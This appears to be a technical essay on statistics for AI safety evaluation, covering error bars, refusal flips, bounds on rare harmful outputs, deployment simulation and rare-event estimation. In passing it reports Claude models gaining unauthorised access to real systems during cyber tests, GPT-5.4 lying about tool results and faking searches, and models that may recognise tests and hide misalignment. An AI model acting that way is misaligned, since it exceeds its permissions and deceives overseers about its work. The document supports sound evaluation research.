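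Suppose an agent solves one task in 9 of 10 runs, while its success rates on similar tasks average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points. In a simplified partial-pooling calculation, the variance between tasks is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the chance variance of a ten-run average is about 0.6 × 0.4 / 10, or 0.024. The task's own result gets a weight of 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.024), or 48%, so the estimate is 60% + 0.48 × 30 points, or about 75%. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the weight would be 90% and the estimate 87%. Partial pooling therefore reduces the effect of a lucky set of ten runs on the estimate, but it can also hide a real difference between one task and the others.

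A Bayesian model also gives the probability that a rate is above a safety threshold, which is more useful than knowing whether the average is 24.9% or 25.1%. The institute's suggested rule for judging two models equivalent needs more caution. Luettgau and colleagues treat them as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With little data this can easily happen by chance, since an interval from 20% to 90% contains almost any result. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference would still be unimportant, and then check whether the whole interval for the difference stays within that limit in both directions.

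### What a results table should state

Miller suggests printing the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and reporting paired differences in a separate table. Together with the later work, this gives a short list:

- the number of questions, and the number of groups if some share a passage, template or project;
- the number of runs per question, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best run;
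- the model version, temperature, reasoning level, scaffold, resource limits and judge;
- whether each "±" is a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, and whether it applies to these questions or to similar ones;
- for each comparison, the difference with its own error, and whether the evaluator paired the questions.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also asks evaluators to report how much results vary between runs on each task, since developers can more easily fix failures that always occur on the same tasks.

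Here is how the two models in the worked example might appear after ten runs each, if the second scored 63%. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Model | Questions × runs | Score, with error for similar questions | Error for these questions | Paired difference, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 × 10 | 60.0% (1.7) | 0.4 | – |
| B | 500 × 10 | 63.0% (1.7) | 0.4 | +3.0 (1.2), 95% interval 0.6 to 5.4 |

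The separate 95% intervals for A and B overlap, but the paired difference is significant. A reader who saw only the scores and their errors might wrongly conclude that the difference is not significant.

The errors in many published tables are unexplained, but a reader can often identify which kind they are by calculating √(a(1 − a) / N) and comparing the result with the published error. For model A, the formula gives 2.2 points.

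| Error printed beside 60% (500 questions, ten runs) | What it probably is |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | The standard error of a single run, which is too wide for an average of ten |
| 1.7 | The standard error for similar questions |
| 1.4 | The standard deviation between runs on the same questions |
| 0.7 | The result of treating all 5,000 answers as independent, which is wrong for either purpose |
| 0.4 | The standard error for these questions only |

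If the printed number is the half-width of a 95% interval, dividing it by 1.96 gives the standard error. When a paper makes claims about general ability, a standard error far below the single-run figure is suspect, because it could be correct only if the questions were nearly all equally hard for the model, which is rare.

The most common mistake is to report an error that reflects only the variation between reruns. Messing finds this in several well-known tests, and quotes OpenAI's own warning that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so an agent that scores 60% in one run has a standard error of 5.2 points. The benchmark's published intervals reflect only the variation between attempts at the same tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and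 scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Reported errors can also be too wide for the comparison being made. Wang points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives unpaired 95% intervals of about 7 points on HumanEval, so readers cannot see differences that a paired analysis might establish. Specialists can also disagree about what a published error measures. Messing classes the error for MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering, as rerun noise alone, while Wang describes it as total noise.

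## Counting harmful completions that appear only sometimes

A harm that appears in one answer out of hundreds or thousands barely changes an average score, so evaluators count such harms separately. For a fixed prompt, they want to know the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. Many safety tests ask each harmful question once and record whether the model refused, so they estimate this probability from a single answer.

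### Refusals that flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests from two standard collections to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose label varied across the five seeds.

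| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, so the flips in that row come from numerical noise or from the judge. Larsen separated the two in part by looking at requests to which a model had given five identical answers. Llama 3.1 did this for 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to only one of them. For Qwen 2.5 the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of 154, so at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. The true number could be much higher, since the judge would produce about 50 flips in total if it were equally inconsistent on the other 722 requests. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent.

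Many flips are also less alarming than a change from refusal to compliance. Over all 20 answers, labels changed on 24.9% of requests on average, but on only 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. The flip rate also depends on the subject of the requests. Of 112 requests related to copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A collection with more copyright requests would therefore have a higher flip rate, even though the model would be no more dangerous.

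Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, because the most common label among three matches the most common label among all 20 for 95% of requests. This rule is sensible for deciding what a model usually does but poor for finding harm, since a model that refuses 12 times and complies 8 times gets the label "refuse". If a model has a 5% probability of giving a harmful answer, three samples would also miss it 86% of the time. An attacker can repeat the request, and Larsen calculates that the median attacker would need about two attempts in the 454 cases where a model complied fully at least once in 20 answers.

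### Exact intervals and the rule of three

An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, remains usable when the count is small or zero, because it works directly with the probability of the count. If k of n independent samples are harmful, the upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer harmful samples would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.025

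The lower limit is the rate at which k or more harmful completions would have a probability of 2.5%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. They are somewhat wider than Wilson intervals, but the extra width is reasonable when the result supports a safety claim.

For the 20 refusals in 400 refund runs, the exact interval is 3.1% to 7.6%. A more serious case comes from a UK AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the exact interval is 10% to 36%. Even at the observed rate of 21%, about one in ten tests with ten runs each would miss the behaviour.

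When there are no harmful samples, the evaluator mostly wants an upper bound, so she can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. The formula then becomes

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if none of n samples is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful completions is about 3/n. A clean result in 300 samples therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean samples. For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the 3 becomes 3.7. Even a few harmful answers quickly increase the number of samples needed for the same bound.

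| Harmful answers found | 95% upper bound after 300 samples | Samples needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 474,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630,000 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,050,000 |

The samples have to be independent, so each run of a prompt needs its own seed. The evaluator also has to fix the number of samples in advance and count every attempt. A developer might run 300 samples, find harm, make a change that has no effect, and try again. If the true rate of harmful completions is 1%, each attempt has a 5% chance of finding none, so over 14 attempts the developer has an even chance of getting at least one harm-free result to publish.

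Even 300,000 samples with no harmful answers may not be enough. A service that gives 10 million answers a day at a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces 100 harmful answers daily. Measuring rates far below 1 in 100,000 by counting requires too many samples, so evaluators have to estimate the probability in other ways.

### One bad prompt or twenty slightly bad ones

On a test with 20 harmful prompts, one model might give harmful answers to a single prompt 40% of the time and never to the other 19, while another might give them to every prompt 2% of the time. Both have an average rate of 2%, so ten runs of each prompt would produce about four harmful answers in 200 for either model.

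Someone who tries the first model's bad prompt five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with 10% for any prompt on the second model. The first model's developer can look for what is special about that prompt, while the second model's developer has a weakness that runs through the whole test. Developers can usually tell the two cases apart by counting the harmful answers to each prompt. The first model's harmful answers all come from one prompt, whereas four harmful answers from the second model would come from four different prompts about three-quarters of the time.

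The average's error bar also differs. Treating the 200 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.0 point. If the 20 prompts are a sample from a larger population with the same pattern, the formula from the previous section gives 2.1 points for the first model, because its rates vary widely between prompts. Even the larger figure understates the uncertainty. If one prompt in 20 is bad across the whole population, a random set of 20 contains no bad prompt 36% of the time, and the test then finds no harmful completions however often the evaluator repeats it.

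More runs therefore cannot make up for a shortage of prompts. With 15,000 runs of each of 20 prompts and no harm, an evaluator has 300,000 clean samples and three separate bounds:

- The average rate over these 20 prompts is below 1 in 100,000.
- The rate on any one of them, chosen in advance, is below 1 in 5,000, because each has only 15,000 samples.
- The share of similar prompts that readily elicit harm is below 14%, because for this purpose the sample size is 20.

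A claim about how the model treats harmful requests in general depends on the third bound. If some prompts are rewordings of others, even that bound is too low.

### When most alarms are false

The bounds above assume that the judge makes no mistakes. When harmful completions are rare, a judge can be right more than 99% of the time and still be wrong about most of the completions it flags.

If 100 of 100,000 answers (0.1%) are harmful, a judge that detects 90% of harmful answers and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones will flag 90 harmful answers and about 500 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the 590 flagged answers are harmful, and the flagged rate of 0.59% is about six times the true rate.

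If the evaluator knows both error rates, she can correct the total:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (0.59 − 0.50) / (90 − 0.50), with all rates in percent, or about 0.1%. A small error in the false alarm rate changes this estimate a lot. If the false alarm rate were 0.55%, the estimate would be 0.04%, and at 0.6% it would be negative. Measuring a false alarm rate of 0.5% to within a standard error of 0.02 percentage points would require about 124,000 harmless answers with reliable labels.

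Having people read the 590 flagged answers takes much less work. They would confirm 90 as harmful, and dividing by the judge's 90% detection rate gives an estimated total of 100. The ten harmful answers the judge missed are harder to find because they are among 99,410 unflagged ones, and a random check of 1,000 would probably find none. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the detection rate separately, by giving the judge answers already known to be harmful. If those examples are more obviously harmful than the real ones, the estimated detection rate will be too high.

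Missed cases matter most when the count is zero. With a detection rate of d, the rule of three becomes 3 / (n × d), so a judge that catches half the harmful answers doubles the upper bound. A search can also miss cases by leaving out the records that contain them. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had left out a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

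The rate of such incidents should be calculated using only runs in which the harm was possible. Dividing four by 481 million would give the wrong rate, because Anthropic deliberately searched a wide range of runs, and a model without internet access could not have entered an outside system.

### Replaying real conversations

A rate measured on hand-written harmful prompts does not show how often users will meet the behaviour. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that uses real conversations instead (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. A judge checks that answer for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers with a given fault is the forecast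 for the new model, and the researchers can check it against real traffic after release.

The team tested the method on GPT-5.4, using conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table gives the rates for six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 answers.

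| Behaviour | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically mean that the real rate was about 7 or 15. Much of this accuracy reflects how little most rates changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay where it was in GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5. The team had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption overall, but it did not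 (p = 0.66).

The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the new rate more accurately than the assumption of no change for eight. It also correctly predicted the direction of such changes for forbidden content in 12 of 13 cases over three releases. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right.

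The largest error, a forecast too low by a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They found this by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again, which should have reproduced the real rates but did not. They estimate that a perfectly faithful simulation would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5.

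Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model. Until the simulation improves, it would be prudent to treat a low forecast as weaker evidence than a high one.

The method also has a detection limit, which OpenAI puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no cases 37% of the time. Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to list must be more common to be detected, because one odd answer is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any, which leaves 0.5% for each. The chance of a behaviour appearing fewer than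 ten times falls to 0.5% when its expected count is 20, so the threshold is 20 in 700,000, or about 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4.

Replaying conversations is harder with agents because their tools depend on files and databases that have since changed. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools, using the original conversation and a copy of the code from that time. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart. When the imitating model had neither the conversation nor the code, that figure was only 11.6%. Another advantage of realistic conversations is that models seldom take them for tests.

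Because only OpenAI has its user conversations, the team tested whether outsiders could use the method with public data. They repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share their chats. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions from the public data about which of two models would misbehave less were correct 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

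Here too, some forecasts missed by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task. WildChat has few conversations of that kind, and about two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages. An outside evaluator can use such data to tell an ordinary chatbot's common faults from its rare ones, but it would be unwise to rely on it for an agent like the shop's.

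### How to word a result of zero

"The model does not produce harmful answers" is a claim that no finite test can support. A report on the test with 20 prompts could instead read:

"We sampled 15,000 answers to each of 20 prompts at temperature 1 and found none harmful. Our judge detected 90% of known harmful answers. At 95% confidence, the average rate on these prompts is below 1.1 in 100,000."

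The report should also explain how the evaluator chose the prompts and whether the model had the same instructions and tools as in deployment. Readers can then see that the bound does not cover a different kind of request or a determined attacker. If nobody has measured the judge's detection rate, the report should make only the weaker claim that the judge flagged nothing.

The difficulty grows when developers use clean results to argue that a model has no hidden dangerous tendencies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this kind of argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report considers it "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe misalignment that shows in all situations and has gone unnoticed. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on Anthropic's own alignment tests. It also lists limitations,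 including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that misalignment confined to certain situations may be harder to find than expected.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight", used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and added no new tests.

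How much a clean test result should reassure a reviewer depends on how often a misaligned model would pass. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model would certainly pass the tests. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the reviewer's estimate from 10% to about 0.6%. If it would pass 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 8%. If the model passes because it recognises the tests, repeating them would help little, since it would recognise them again. Developers can learn more by training faults into copies of a model and counting how many the tests detect.

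## Estimating harm rates too low to count

A harm rate of one in a million can come from rare harmful answers to ordinary prompts, or from rare prompts that produce harm nearly every time. Resampling an ordinary prompt can measure how often it gets a harmful answer, but not how often users will send the rare prompts.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the general problem of estimating the probability of an output too rare for random sampling to find, which they call low probability estimation. They studied rare prompts, and later researchers extended the idea to rare answers, where the methods are easier to follow.

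### Ten thousand answers to the same prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection, without trying to trick them into complying. They took one greedy answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

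| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from five requests to about 230. The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until each request had about 1,000 answers, and less safe after that.

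Checking whether at least one of 10,000 answers is harmful makes the result very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer on 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. But the judge flagged answers to only 18% of Olmo-3-7B's requests, so its false alarm rate on that model's answers can hardly be above 2 in 100,000. If the rate is similar for the other models, most of the 74% of requests flagged for Llama-3.1-8B did produce a harmful answer.

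### Sampling from an altered model

Taking 10,000 answers to every prompt is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead, an old technique for estimating rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. With k answers x_1 to x_k from the altered model, the estimated harm rate of the original is

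estimate = (1/k) × Σ_i h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here h is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not, p is the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer, and q is the same probability for the altered model. The ratio p/q is the answer's weight. The altered model writes the answer with probability q, and each occurrence counts for p/q, so on average the answer contributes p, the same as if the original model were sampled.

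Suppose an evaluator samples 500 answers from an altered model, and the judge labels 100 of them harmful. If those 100 have a mean weight of 0.0005, the estimated harm rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have about a 95% chance of including no harmful ones, because 0.9999^500 is about 0.95.

The precision of the estimate depends on how much the weights vary. If all 100 harmful answers weighed exactly 0.0005, the standard error would be about 9% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers to match that precision. But suppose one answer weighs 0.02 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.03. That answer supplies 40% of the estimate. Without it, the evaluator would have reported 0.6 in 10,000. By a common measure, the effective sample size, these 100 harmful answers give about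 as much precision as six equally weighted ones.

Long answers make this worse because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the altered model makes each token of a 200-token answer about 4% more probable than the original does, the weight is about 0.0005. At the same rate, the weight of a 2,000-token answer would be about 10^−33, and small differences between answers would change it enormously.

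Angell and colleagues have two ways of keeping the altered model close to the original. They can take only the first part of each answer from the altered model and the rest from the original, so the ratio is exactly 1 for every token after the switch. They can also mix the two models' probabilities at each token. If the original contributes 10% of the mixture, no single token's ratio can exceed 10. They compare many combinations of alteration strength, switching point and mixture on a tenth of the prompts, then use the best one for the whole test.

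The estimate is valid only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original could. If half of the original's harmful answers are in French and the altered model never writes French, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the evaluator won't be able to detect the error from the samples. Mixing in some of the original model ensures that every answer remains possible, though some may still be too rare to appear in the samples. The evaluator also needs the exact token probabilities of both models, computed at the temperature used in deployment. With this method, she needs the model's weights as well, in order to alter it.

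In tests on the five models, importance sampling matched the accuracy of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, with the largest reductions where the behaviour was rarest. Angell and colleagues say that 500 samples are enough for rates of about 1 in 10,000. Their evidence is weakest at that rate, because they checked the estimates against only 10,000 plain samples. If one of those samples is harmful, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, so agreement with the plain-sampling rate is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. They also left out prompts with no harmful answer among the 10,000. A prompt with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 could therefore enter the comparison only if a harmful answer appeared by chance, which would make its reference rate at least ten times too high.

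A second experiment gives better support. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and used importance sampling to pick the most harmful rewording. For a subset of 100 requests, they then used ordinary sampling to collect 100 answers to each original and each chosen rewording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the chosen rewordings, and the figures for Phi-4 were 5% and 31%. The estimates therefore reflected real differences that a small ordinary test would mostly have missed.

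### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Importance sampling uses only the original model and the altered, less safe one. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use a series of blends of the two. For each token, they take a weighted average of the two models' scores, where α is the original's share, so the blends range from the altered model at α = 0 to the original at α = 1. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, stop where compliance becomes too rare to observe, and extend the trend to α = 1.

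They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α increases. If a blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α. Raising α from 0.7 to 1 therefore lowers the rate by another factor of 10^1.5, to about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,200.

The "30×" in the title comes from a sorting task. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the small model Qwen 3 4B had not complied with in 100 runs, and tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. This shows that the method can find the riskier prompts, which is easier than estimating each prompt's rate correctly. They acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not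 hold for other models or behaviours.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach that combines samples from a series of distributions, each tilted further towards the rare behaviour. Its experiments measured the readability of children's stories written by a small model, so they provide little evidence about safety failures.

### Spending samples on promising beginnings

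Splitting methods break a rare event into a series of more common steps. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 might require passing five stages, with a 1 in 10 chance of passing each stage once it is reached. The evaluator keeps the samples that pass each stage, copies them to replace the ones that failed, and continues from there, rather than waiting for one sample to pass all five.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) applies this to partly written answers, using a technique from molecular simulation. Every token comes from the original model, so there is no need to build an altered one.

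1. Start a fixed number of answers, each with an equal weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Let the model extend every answer by a few tokens, then pause.
3. Group the partial answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful.
4. Draw a new set of partial answers from each group, so that every group has about the same number. Divide each group's total weight equally among its new members.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

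Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them seem more likely than the rest to end in harm. After the redrawing, there are 50 ordinary answers with a weight of 0.0196 each and 50 riskier ones with a weight of 0.0004 each. If five of the riskier answers end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Plain sampling with 100 answers would usually have found no harmful answers.

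The estimate is correct on average however the evaluator groups the answers, because copying an answer always divides its weight among the copies. Poor grouping makes the estimate more variable, and can make it even more variable than plain sampling would. The evaluator can group partial answers by a judge's score, but the opening words of an answer often don't show where it is heading. Liu and colleagues therefore group answers at first by the model's internal activations, which can show this, and switch to the judge's score later.

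The test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, with an opening that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping did as well as plain sampling with about twice as many samples. Using only the judge's score did only as well as plain sampling with 0.38 times as many samples, and random grouping only as well as plain sampling with 0.18 times as many.

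A twofold gain is useful, but such rates are still hard to measure. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs of 14,336 samples each was 1.6 times the true rate. Reducing it to 20% of the true rate would take about 930,000 samples, compared with 2 million for plain sampling.

Liu and colleagues also ran the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues on this task. Its average over 40 runs was 35% too high, while the best versions of Liu and colleagues' own method were within about 4%. Chance could explain that gap, since the standard error of the importance sampling average was about 47% of the true rate. The spread between runs is more informative. By the formula that gives the twofold gain, each importance sample was worth only about 0.6 plain samples here, compared with the 10 to 20 that Angell and colleagues report on larger models. The saving evidently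 depends heavily on the model, the behaviour and how well the altered copy suits them.

In five runs of 1,024 samples each on StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted method came closer to the reference rates than importance sampling in all three categories. Two of those rates, 2.6% and 3.8%, are high enough to estimate by counting harmful responses, and plain sampling would have varied about as little between runs as the weighted method. At the third rate, 0.25%, the weighted method's estimates had a standard deviation of 27% of the reference rate, compared with an expected 62% for plain sampling.

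The weighted method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and reused the old samples to estimate the new rate. One version of their method gave 28.5, while importance sampling gave 12.1 because its altered model had been tuned to the narrower definition and seldom wrote stories that were toxic only under the wider one.

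### Rare prompts and single tokens

Rare prompts need a different calculation because the randomness is in what users send. Wu and Hilton draw inputs at random from a fixed distribution, use greedy decoding, and ask how often a particular token is the model's first output. The task is simple enough that they can check the answers, at least for very small models.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July, tackle the same task with adaptive multilevel splitting. They score each candidate by how far the target token's score is ahead of, or behind, the best of the others. The rare event is a score of at least zero. They set a series of rising levels L_1, L_2 and so on up to L_K = 0, and write its probability as a product:

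P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L_1) × P(score ≥ L_2 | score ≥ L_1) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_{K−1})

At each level, the method discards the candidates that fall short, copies the rest, and varies the copies slightly so that they spread out again. The share of candidates that reaches each level estimates one factor. The method is called "adaptive" because it sets each level from the current candidates' scores, so that no single step is too hard.

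Varying a text slightly is difficult, since changing one word can have a large effect. Parulekar and Liu instead vary the list of numbers that the model computes just before it scores the next token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the token, and a common failure on this task is that it finds none and returns an estimate of zero. Their method avoids this but adds an assumption, because they have to fit a distribution to the lists that ordinary inputs produce, and a poor fit makes the estimate unreliable.

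The tests used models with one, two and four layers and tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Estimates were compared with reference rates from 4.3 billion random inputs. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better than the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method did better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model might well prefer a method that overestimates, but one deciding which of many alarms to investigate would not.

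### Forecasting the worst prompt

An evaluator can sample real users' prompts, even though nobody can specify their distribution exactly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such a sample to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. They measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt and extrapolate from how fast it rises among the worst ones.

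They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a forecast can continue upwards without implying a probability above 100%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that for ψ it is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a high value x is

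S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β)

with μ and β setting the position and the spread. For large x, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives log S(x) = −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line, and the tail of the individual scores has the same shape.

Now let ψ(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S is 1/n there, so

−log n = −(ψ(n) − μ)/β, which gives ψ(n) = μ + β log n

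Converting back to probabilities gives

−log p(n) = C × n^(−β), where C = exp(−μ)

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

For example, suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the top 1-in-1,000 has 0.001. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Repeatedly multiplying −log₁₀ p by 0.75 gives the rest of the table.

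| Share of prompts that are at least this bad | −log10 of the elicitation probability | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

The worst of 100,000 prompts would give a harmful answer about once in 50 tries, although no prompt in a test of 1,000 did so more than about once in 1,000 tries. If the probability had kept growing tenfold with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast would have been 10% for the worst of 100,000 and an impossible 1,000% for the worst of 10 million.

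The worst prompt need not account for most of the harm. Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt gets one answer:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

If harm rates follow the curve in the table, the worst of 100,000 prompts would contribute about 0.02 harmful answers on average, and the worst 1,000 together would contribute about 0.5. Those 1,000 prompts alone would make the aggregate risk about 40%, and blocking only the worst one would hardly reduce it.

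### How good the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous subjects and used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

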